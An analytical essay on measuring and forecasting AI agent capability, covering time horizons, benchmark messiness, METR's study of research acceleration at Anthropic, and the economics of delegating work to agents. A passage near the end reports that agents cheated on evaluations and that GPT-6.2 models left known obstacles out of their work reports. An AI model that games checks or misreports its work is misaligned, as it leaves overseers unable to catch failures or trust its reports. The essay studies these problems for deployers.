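Even in software, where automatic checks are common, their results can differ from a person's judgment. METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject many of the agents' patches (proposed changes to code) that pass the automated tests. Tests typically check what the code does, but maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards. For example, a patch may fix the reported bug by copying 200 lines from elsewhere in the project and still pass the tests.

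Stricter standards can shorten a time horizon by a surprising amount. Suppose maintainers reject 30% of the patches that pass the tests, regardless of task length. An agent then needs to pass the tests 71% of the time to have an even chance of acceptance. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as Opus 4.5's does, this reduces its 50% horizon by a factor of almost five. If maintainers rejected half of the patches that pass, the agent would have to pass the tests every time to reach 50% acceptance, so it would have no 50% horizon.

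A rejected patch may still be useful. If a maintainer can clean it up in ten minutes, it may have saved them an afternoon of work. Maintainers also reject some human patches, so a fair comparison would require them to review agent and human patches without knowing which are which.

Kwa and colleagues studied the same problem within their own suite by scoring tasks for messiness. They estimated that success fell by about eight percentage points for each point of messiness. At that rate, four or five extra points would be enough to explain the difference between the 82% and 75% from METR's formula and the 46% and 35% at OpenAI. That much extra messiness is plausible, since they expected writing a good research paper to be messier than any task in the suite.

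This doesn't establish that messiness explains the gap. The estimate comes from older models and tidier tasks, and the penalty may be different for newer models and messier tasks. The messiness score also combines novelty with other factors, which would have to be measured separately to find out what goes wrong.

### Novelty, missing context and slow feedback

Agents may do worse at real work because it requires new ideas, because they lack information their human colleagues have, or because they can't quickly tell whether they are on the right track. Most real tasks involve some of each, in unequal amounts. The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

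| Work | New idea needed? | Context supplied? | Quick check available? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Rarely | Mostly, in logs | Often | 79% success |
| Writing code for inference and serving | Sometimes | Partly | For some faults | 25% success |
| Speeding up an optimised training program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gains of up to 1.5% |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Rarely | Probably | No | Worse than people |
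| Designing useful AI evaluations | Yes | Partly | No | None useful |

The training program provides the best evidence that novelty matters, because agents working on it had nearly all the information they needed and could measure every attempt. The program comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR gave six models the record-holding program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run for computing and the models' own costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

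The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that each 1% speedup takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, so $10,000 of human work would gain about 4%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. The agents could therefore make sensible changes but had trouble finding big improvements that earlier contestants had missed.

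The human cost is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. People also struggle to find new improvements, and told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The agents also predate Astra. But missing context and slow feedback do not easily explain the result, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that only three of 252 solutions to research and engineering tasks were novel.

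OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. They attributed all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra to people and said models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of OpenAI's report, some who worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change, Infobae reports. People may overestimate their own share of a joint idea, so these accounts are weak evidence of how much the models contributed. Still, they suggest that novelty is becoming less of an obstacle, at least when an expert can recognise a good suggestion.

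Researchers at an AI company launch training runs routinely, so when agents fail at this task, missing context is a more likely explanation than a lack of new ideas. A researcher may know that one group of machines has been unreliable all week, or that a colleague needs the results in a particular format, but the agent may have no way of knowing either.

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, somewhat supports this explanation. Its tasks, such as writing legal briefs and sales forecasts, come from 44 occupations, and experts compared work by models and people without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models did well when a task came with a brief, the data and clear requirements. They seemed to do less well in occupations where people build relationships slowly or have to work out what a client wants. These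 occupations differ in other ways too, and the models tested are now old. Missing context may also partly explain why the patches were rejected, since a project's standards are often unwritten.

But being an outsider doesn't always seriously handicap an agent. OpenAI's agents answered 72% of technical questions successfully, and colleagues told the company that the agents excel at fixing problems with its internal research systems. Attendance fell at the office hours several teams held for such problems, and one team stopped holding them. These agents evidently find a lot of local knowledge in code, logs and documents, so missing context should matter most when it exists only in people's heads. One way to test this would be to have the researcher write down everything relevant before the agent starts. If launches then succeeded much more often, the missing information was the problem.

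Feedback lets an agent notice and correct mistakes during a task. Developers also need it during training, to score attempts and reward the good ones. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where solutions can be checked automatically, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. Agents may therefore have had little training on the same tasks that give them no feedback as they work.

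Scoring philosophical arguments is the best example of this in METR's results. The model presumably sees the whole argument and doesn't have to invent anything, so neither context nor novelty is an obvious obstacle. Yet models did worse than people. They may be worse at philosophy, or they may disagree with the human judges about what makes an argument good. A lack of practice with reliable feedback is a plausible cause of both.

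Agents can do worse on tasks with quick checks than on tasks without them. In OpenAI's data, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, where no program can tell whether a summary is clear, but only 25% of inference and serving tasks, where running the code is at least a basic check. One reason may be that people, or the classifier, accept an adequate summary more readily than adequate code. Another may be that the quick checks in serving systems miss the important faults. For example, a change can pass every test on one machine and still slow down thousands of machines the next day.

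OpenAI's staff also reported that problem. According to TechRadar, agents often need close supervision because work that seems complete can contain mistakes that are hard for people to correct. Faster feedback would help only if it revealed these mistakes. An agent whose tests all pass has no reason to keep looking, so it may need a better test or a colleague who knows what usually breaks.

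## Forecasting from each measure

Most forecasts of what AI agents will be able to do start from the time horizon, not from scores on novel tasks. The horizon is measured in units of time, so a forecast of "a month's work by 2028" makes sense to people who know nothing about METR's tasks. METR's series goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, which is long enough to show a trend. The horizon also has no maximum, because one can always think of a longer task.

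*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay written shortly after METR's original paper, explains why ordinary benchmarks are less useful for forecasting. Models soon reach the top of any benchmark, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. In 2013, a forecaster could have extended the curve for speech recognition by two years, but couldn't have used it to predict that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. METR avoids this problem by placing tasks from different collections on one scale, the time they take humans, at least until models can do even the longest tasks.

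### Extrapolating the horizon

If the horizon doubles every T months, the time it takes to grow from h to H is

months = T × log₂(H/h)

According to press accounts of METR's November results, the best models have a 50% horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it from 40 hours takes 2.06 doublings. That would take about 7 months at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 14 months at the 7-month doubling time in METR's original paper. If we count from Astra's release in September 2026, models would reach a one-month horizon in April 2027 at the faster rate or November 2027 at the slower one.

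The table extends the calculation to longer tasks. Its last column starts with a doubling time of 3.6 months and makes each doubling 10% shorter than the one before.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings from 40 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doublings that get shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months | 16 months |
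| 100 working years | 12.3 | 44 months | 86 months | 26 months |

Shortening doubling times make almost no difference to the forecast date for a month of work, but they make the date for a century of work a year and a half earlier. If the doubling times kept shortening, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from less than half the central estimate to more than five times it. If the figure of 40 hours is equally uncertain, the true horizon could be from 17 to 220 hours. Models with a 220-hour horizon could already complete half of month-long tasks, while models with a 17-hour horizon would take another 12 months to reach that level at the faster pace or 23 at the slower one.

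Requiring higher reliability delays the date further. If the best models' success rate falls with task length as slowly as Opus 4.5's did, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of less than four. Raising that 80% horizon to 167 hours would take about 20 months at the faster pace. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast a much wider gap for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. By the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A time horizon forecast therefore means little unless it specifies the success rate and the kind of task.

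Forecasters also disagree about which doubling time will hold. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow that year or the next. Developers had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, so they could easily multiply the computing power they used for it. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their total computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet. However, one commenter on the post thought that the 80% horizon had already returned to its earlier, slower trend after o3. If so, the success rate a forecaster picks affects the trend as well as the starting point.

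Other forecasts have turned out too cautious. The paper *Think Fast* measured horizons on questions that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Less than half a year after the data ended, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the low end of the estimate's full range, eight minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

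### From a horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses time horizons to forecast a milestone called the "Automated Coder". An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon far surpass people.

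The forecasters first have to judge how long a horizon such a system would need. As the AI Futures Project explained in August 2026, they then use that horizon to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires, rather than simply extending METR's line to that length. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. The forecast date is when a leading company would have enough of it.

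The required horizon has a large effect on the date. In the table above, requiring 100 working years instead of one adds two years at the faster pace. In the AI Futures Project's comparison of its members' forecasts, Eli Lifland describes Kokotajlo's argument that an automated coder could start with a shorter horizon, as long as it improves so fast that its horizon is always longer than its next task. Lifland writes that he doesn't fully understand this reasoning. A simpler argument for a shorter requirement is that companies already split a year's project into pieces of a few weeks. An agent that could do each piece might complete the whole project, although splitting it well is also hard.

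The forecast also depends on whether growth is faster than exponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability, including straight lines and hyperbolic curves that get ever steeper, and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. Because developers can introduce reasoning only once, this is better evidence for a single speed-up than for continuing acceleration.

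Forecasters also need to allow for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work. If real tasks are so much messier that an agent can only complete ones a quarter as long as those it completes in METR's suite, the required horizon on METR's scale is four times as long and the forecast date is two doubling times later.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group shortened its timelines slightly again in its August update. All these forecasts predate METR's November results.

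The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives the group's switch to Time Horizon 1.1 as one reason for the April change. The new suite shortened the doubling time for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In a simple extrapolation from Opus 4.5's five hours to a working year, the shorter doubling time alone brings the date forward by nearly six months. Part of the revision may therefore reflect a change in METR's tasks more than any new ability in the models.

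The medians also reflect considerations outside the model. Lifland guesses that the biggest difference between him and Kokotajlo on these is intuition. To Kokotajlo, recent progress in coding agents seems to lead to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

### The shape of novelty scores

Scores on novel tasks are much harder to extrapolate. In the spring of 2026, successive leading models scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3. Extrapolating from those scores would have led to a forecast of no progress, but scores rose steeply within months.

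Steady improvement can produce this pattern. In the earlier invented example of how one ability could explain both kinds of score, the games had a difficulty of 1.8 and a sharpness, α, of 3. On such a test, a model's score rises from about 0.5% to 8%, 65% and 97% as its capability rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. The real best scores with the standard harness were 0.50% in March, 7.78% in early July and 62.7% in September, so they could easily have come from equal steps in capability.

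A forecaster could have fitted this curve only afterwards, because while all scores are near zero, there is no way to tell how sharply a test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model at 0.5% needs to gain 1.8 units of capability to reach 50% if α is 3, but 5.3 units if α is 1. At the current pace of progress, the smaller gain could take a few months and the larger one a year or more. Because of the harness, a forecast for September could also have been right about Astra and still missed its score by 37 points.

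Scores also stop being informative near the top of the scale, because a model at 99% and a far better one differ by at most a point. The ARC Prize Foundation then has to make a new test. It has done so twice, in March 2025 and March 2026, and each time scores started again near zero on a new scale. A chart joining the three tests would therefore falsely show abilities collapsing on those dates.

One could instead forecast how long the next test will last. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for about five years. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 16 months before a model passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months, counting scores with adapted harnesses. But these are only three cases, and the shrinking times have at least two explanations. Models may be getting better at unfamiliar tasks, or developers may be getting quicker at preparing models for each new format.

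Novelty scores are more useful for checking how broadly a horizon forecast applies. METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks, and developers train models heavily on such tasks. If models improve only at the kinds of tasks they are trained on, the trend is weak evidence of when agents will manage a year of work in a field with few training tasks. A test that is new to the models can show whether they have also improved at tasks developers didn't train them for.

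For this purpose, scores from a test's first day are the most useful, because nobody has had a chance to practise. The launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 are more informative than Astra's score, since Astra's developer had had months to prepare by September. If the Foundation released a fourth test and existing models scored 60% on it the same day, forecasters would have a much better reason to apply the horizon trend outside software.

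### Naam's comparison with real work

Even within software and AI research, the horizon on benchmark tasks can differ greatly from the horizon on real ones. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the popular forecasts are badly wrong. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own data imply because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

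He compared these figures with the 80% horizons that the models' ECI scores would suggest on METR's suite. Those were about nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long as the real horizon, and about six hours at Google, 41 times as long. By his count, the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

The conversion from ECI to a time horizon is open to question. *Over eight months of progress in two* used such a conversion to give Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 87 hours, when METR could reliably measure only up to 16 hours. But the gap doesn't depend on the conversion. The METR chart in Naam's post shows an 80% horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview in early 2026, already 15 times his figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google.

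Part of the gap may exist because METR's times are closer to a newcomer's, and Naam accepts that an expert can be up to ten times as fast. If learning an unfamiliar codebase takes about an hour, as METR's few timings suggest, a task that takes an insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer 76 minutes. On METR's scale, the gap would then shrink from 33-fold to about 7-fold at OpenAI, and from 41-fold to about 5-fold at Google. This assumes that the companies estimated how long their own experts would need.

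A second reply is that a constant gap delays a forecast without changing its slope. If agents always manage a 33rd of the length on real tasks that they manage on benchmarks, the real horizon doubles just as often but lags by five doublings, which is 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 35 months at a doubling time of seven months. Naam himself notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, so his more important claim is that the gap is growing. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

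The success rates OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough test of this. If OpenAI's two bands represent three-hour and six-hour tasks, fitting a METR-style curve to each month's rates gives these horizons.

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 54 minutes | 141 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

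The October figure for 80% success is close to Naam's 16 minutes. A benchmark horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8-fold between March and October. The gap would then have grown by about half at 50% success and roughly tripled at 80%, which supports Naam.

But this result is fragile, because each curve rests on two points and the 80% horizon lies far below the shortest tasks in the data. If agents had succeeded at 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.6 months, the same rate as the reported benchmark trend, and the 80% horizon every 4.5 months. A difference of two percentage points is easily within the error of OpenAI's estimates, and the mix of tasks also changed. These data are not enough to determine whether the gap is constant.

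The answer would change the dates by less than one might expect. The agents' 50% horizon was 141 minutes in October, and it would have to double 6.1 times to reach a month of OpenAI's research work. That would take about 22 months at the benchmark's pace, until August 2028, or 31 months at the slower pace from the table, until May 2029. The same extrapolation on METR's tasks gave April 2027. Naam's comparison is therefore a good reason to add a year or two to a forecast that assumes benchmark horizons hold for real work, and more if the job requires 80% success. It is weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow, because by the same curves OpenAI's agents managed tasks 2.6 times as long in October as in March.

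### METR's study of Anthropic

All these extrapolations would underestimate the pace of progress if AI were already speeding up AI research. METR looked for such an effect inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, the results of unreleased models and interviews with staff.

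METR found that the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The index includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest models, was 1.7.

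METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls this number very uncertain. Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and used it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

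The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published scores differently, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the study. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 last year. We should expect another 19 points next year if the whole rise reflects a faster pace, but only 14 if five of the points came from a one-off jump. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic let it publish. He is right, but this makes the public case for a doubled pace weaker than METR's own.

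Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with its rivals' models instead of its own earlier ones, so some of it may be catching up. METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The time horizon doesn't clearly show a doubled pace. For models since 2024, it was already doubling about every three months on Time Horizon 1.1. Twice that pace would be a doubling every six weeks, but METR's November results reportedly show one every 3.6 months. This doesn't contradict the Anthropic study, because the suites differ and the horizons don't include Anthropic's unreleased models. Still, a forecast that used the study to shorten the doubling time to six weeks would conflict with the reported horizons.

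Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubled pace would imply a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. In her model, capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute used to provide half the growth and keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If compute provided a third, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to be cautious.

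Better algorithms require researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the square of the acceleration, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests around ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

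Cotra concludes that the speed-up could compound, with better models making researchers faster still. Extrapolated naively, this leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also include faster-than-exponential growth, but Cotra's argument adds a possible mechanism and some evidence for it. However, the evidence covers only one change of pace, which can't show whether another will follow. METR saw no sign that a lack of computing power, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its view of these obstacles changed several times during the study.

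The study also doesn't show how much the models have improved at work without clear feedback. Its index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate their overall improvement. Suppose a researcher spends half their time on coding and experiments with clear results, and the other half choosing what to investigate. If agents do the first half instantly but can't help with the second, the researcher becomes only twice as fast, however high the index rises.

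The index could also understate progress. METR points out that scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't begun rising much faster, even though models have begun to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. But mathematicians can check a proof, while it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. METR's judgment tasks come closer to choosing a research direction. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, but a single round of results can't show whether models now improve faster at such work than before. To find out, METR would have to give the same judgment tasks to models from well before and well after October 2025, and have judges score the results without knowing which model produced them.

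## Deciding what an agent may do unsupervised

Before a company lets an agent work alone, it needs to know how often the agent succeeds at the company's own tasks, how much damage a failure would do, and how likely someone is to catch a failure in time. Time horizons and novelty scores provide none of these. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter post written after METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, argued that a new autonomy record wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to let agents work unsupervised. Simple arithmetic shows why their caution can be reasonable.

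### The success rate at which delegation pays

Suppose an agent saves a company $400 each time it completes a job, and each failure that nobody catches costs $4,000. With a success rate of p, the average gain per job is 400p − 4,000(1 − p) dollars. The company comes out ahead only if p is above 4,000/4,400, or about 91%. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten therefore loses the company an average of $40 per job.

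Now suppose an employee checks every result, at a cost of $60, and catches 80% of the failures. A caught failure costs nothing beyond the check, because staff then do the job as they would have done without the agent. Only a fifth of failures now cost $4,000, so the average gain is 400p − 800(1 − p) − 60, which is positive above 72%. In general, delegation pays if the success rate is above

p* = (c + (1 − d)L) / (S + (1 − d)L)

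Here S is the saving from a success, L is the loss from an uncaught failure, c is the cost of the check, and d is the share of failures the check catches.

| Check | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| $60, catches 50% of failures | 86% |
| $60, catches 80% | 72% |
| $60, catches 95% | 43% |
| $60, catches all | 15% |

A company may find it easier to improve its check from 80% to 95% than to find an agent that succeeds nearly 30 percentage points more often. The cost of running the agent also raises the success rate it needs, just as the cost of the check does. At $40 per job, the required rate would rise from 72% to 75%. Running agents can be expensive. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

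The calculation also gives the longest job worth delegating. If the saving, the loss and the cost of checking all grow in proportion to the length of the job, the required success rates stay at 91% and 72% while the agent's success rate falls as jobs get longer. With the 40-hour horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra and the slope of Claude Opus 4.5's curve, delegation would be worthwhile for jobs of up to about eight hours with the 80% check and up to 47 minutes without a check. The rough curve for OpenAI's own research tasks in October gives 34 minutes with the check and four minutes without. Both figures are far below the shortest tasks in OpenAI's data, so they show only how much stricter the requirement becomes. Even METR's 80% horizon would be too lenient for a company that needs a 91% success rate.

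A company can measure the success rate with a trial on its own jobs. To be 95% confident that an agent is above the 91% bar, it would need 32 successes in a row. Nine in a row are enough for the 72% bar. The share of failures caught is harder to measure, because missed failures don't appear in the company's records. To estimate it, the company can plant known mistakes in some results and count how many the reviewers find, or have an expert check a sample of approved work much more thoroughly than usual.

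A short trial can also badly underestimate the cost of failure. If 99% of failures cost $1,000 and 1% cost $301,000, the average is $4,000, but any failures in a trial of a few dozen jobs would almost certainly all be $1,000 ones. The company would then set the success rate required for unchecked work at 71% instead of 91%.

### When the inputs are unfamiliar

Suppose a company tests an invoice-processing agent on bills from its regular suppliers. Then a new supplier sends an invoice that subtracts an old credit from the amount due, something the agent has never handled. The agent is more likely to get this invoice wrong, and the employee who checks its work is more likely to miss the mistake because there is no usual amount to compare it with. The table gives invented rates for both kinds of invoice, with the same costs as before.

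| Invoices | Agent succeeds | Check catches | Uncaught failures per 100 jobs | Average gain per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 80% of failures | 2 | $220 |
| Unfamiliar | 60% | 50% of failures | 20 | −$620 |

The agent fails four times as often on unfamiliar invoices as on familiar ones, and each failure is two and a half times as likely to go uncaught, so uncaught failures are ten times as common. The company would lose $140 per unfamiliar job if only the success rate fell, but would still gain $100 if only the check got worse.

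A trial on routine invoices would show a gain of $220 per job, but the gain disappears if 26% of jobs are unfamiliar. The agent's overall success rate would still be 82%, above the 72% bar. The bar is misleading because it assumes that the check catches 80% of failures on every kind of job. Companies therefore need to know the agent's success rate and the share of failures the check catches for each kind of input. A higher score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a model will cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show how much better, and it has no bearing on how well the employee copes.

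Agents can also make their own failures harder to catch. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. An automatic check is least reliable when an agent cheats, which is also when the deployer most needs it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An employee who reads only the agent's summary would then catch fewer failures than one who inspects the result.

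### Measuring reliability

An average success rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is, so researchers also use pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If p is the agent's success rate on one task and its attempts are independent, pass^k for that task is pᵏ, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

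For example, an agent with an 80% chance on every task has a pass@5 of almost 100% but a pass^5 of only 33%. Another agent that always completes four fifths of the tasks and never the rest has an average, pass@5 and pass^5 of 80%. A mathematician who can recognise a correct proof might prefer the first agent and run it five times. A company that needs the same report every morning would do better with the second, if the report is one of the tasks it can do.

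Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with 12 measures in total:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
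- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks the rules it was given, and how serious the violations are.

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers dropped 24 other τ-bench tasks because of errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing.

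Accuracy rose substantially over these two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Models often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Most handled broken tools and changed formats well, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could still make some of them fail.

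Agents could have become much more useful for unsupervised work despite these results, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest therefore gets a perfect consistency score. It would get the same score if it improved to always completing 90% of them, although a deployer would benefit greatly. The overall score also falls when an agent takes different steps to the same correct result, which matters to an auditor but perhaps not to anyone else.

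The measured consistency was low, so unpredictable failures were a problem on these tasks. METR's data look more consistent, since most models' runs on a given task all succeeded or all failed. That may be because METR's suite covers a very wide range of task lengths, so many of its tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model to produce mixed results.

For deployers, predictability may be the most valuable of the four dimensions. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 jobs and marks 30 results as doubtful, including 18 of its 20 failures. Staff can redo those 30 jobs. The agent succeeded at 68 of the other 70, or 97%, which is above the 91% bar, so the company can accept those results without a check.

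An agent's confidence ratings can show which jobs to check only if it is less confident about its failures than about its successes. Researchers call this discrimination. Good calibration isn't enough, because an agent that reports 80% confidence on every job and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which jobs to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. This fits the worry about unfamiliar inputs, since agents seem less able to recognise their own failures on GAIA, which has the more varied tasks. The evidence is limited to these two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

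The researchers recommend demanding more reliability from agents with more autonomy. Coding assistants became popular despite frequent mistakes because programmers review their suggestions. The researchers keep safety out of the overall score, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average. The invented $301,000 failure is the same kind of problem.

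### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with its models, both in its coding agent, Claude Code, and through the interface that other companies use to build their own agents. In Claude Code, a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, though this figure later fell somewhat.

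People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience with it. New users let it act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of mistakes caught. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

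Anthropic thinks there is a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the length of these turns with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while acknowledging that the two aren't directly comparable. The comparison is weak evidence of an overhang, because the horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs and requires only 50% success. In the earlier example, a 50% success rate wouldn't justify delegation even with a check that catches 80% of failures. Anthropic's data from its own staff is better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

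Other companies' agents mostly did low-risk work. About 73% of their actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even a small share can add up, though. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that takes 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so a company should count them in its own. (A Claude model made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether people reviewed the work later.)

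People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably more common. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day, and more than 10% of them ran at least 16 agents at once. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day reviewing that much work would have only about ten minutes for each hour of it. At this scale, people have to rely on other agents or automatic monitors for much of the checking.

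### Long runs and unforeseen actions

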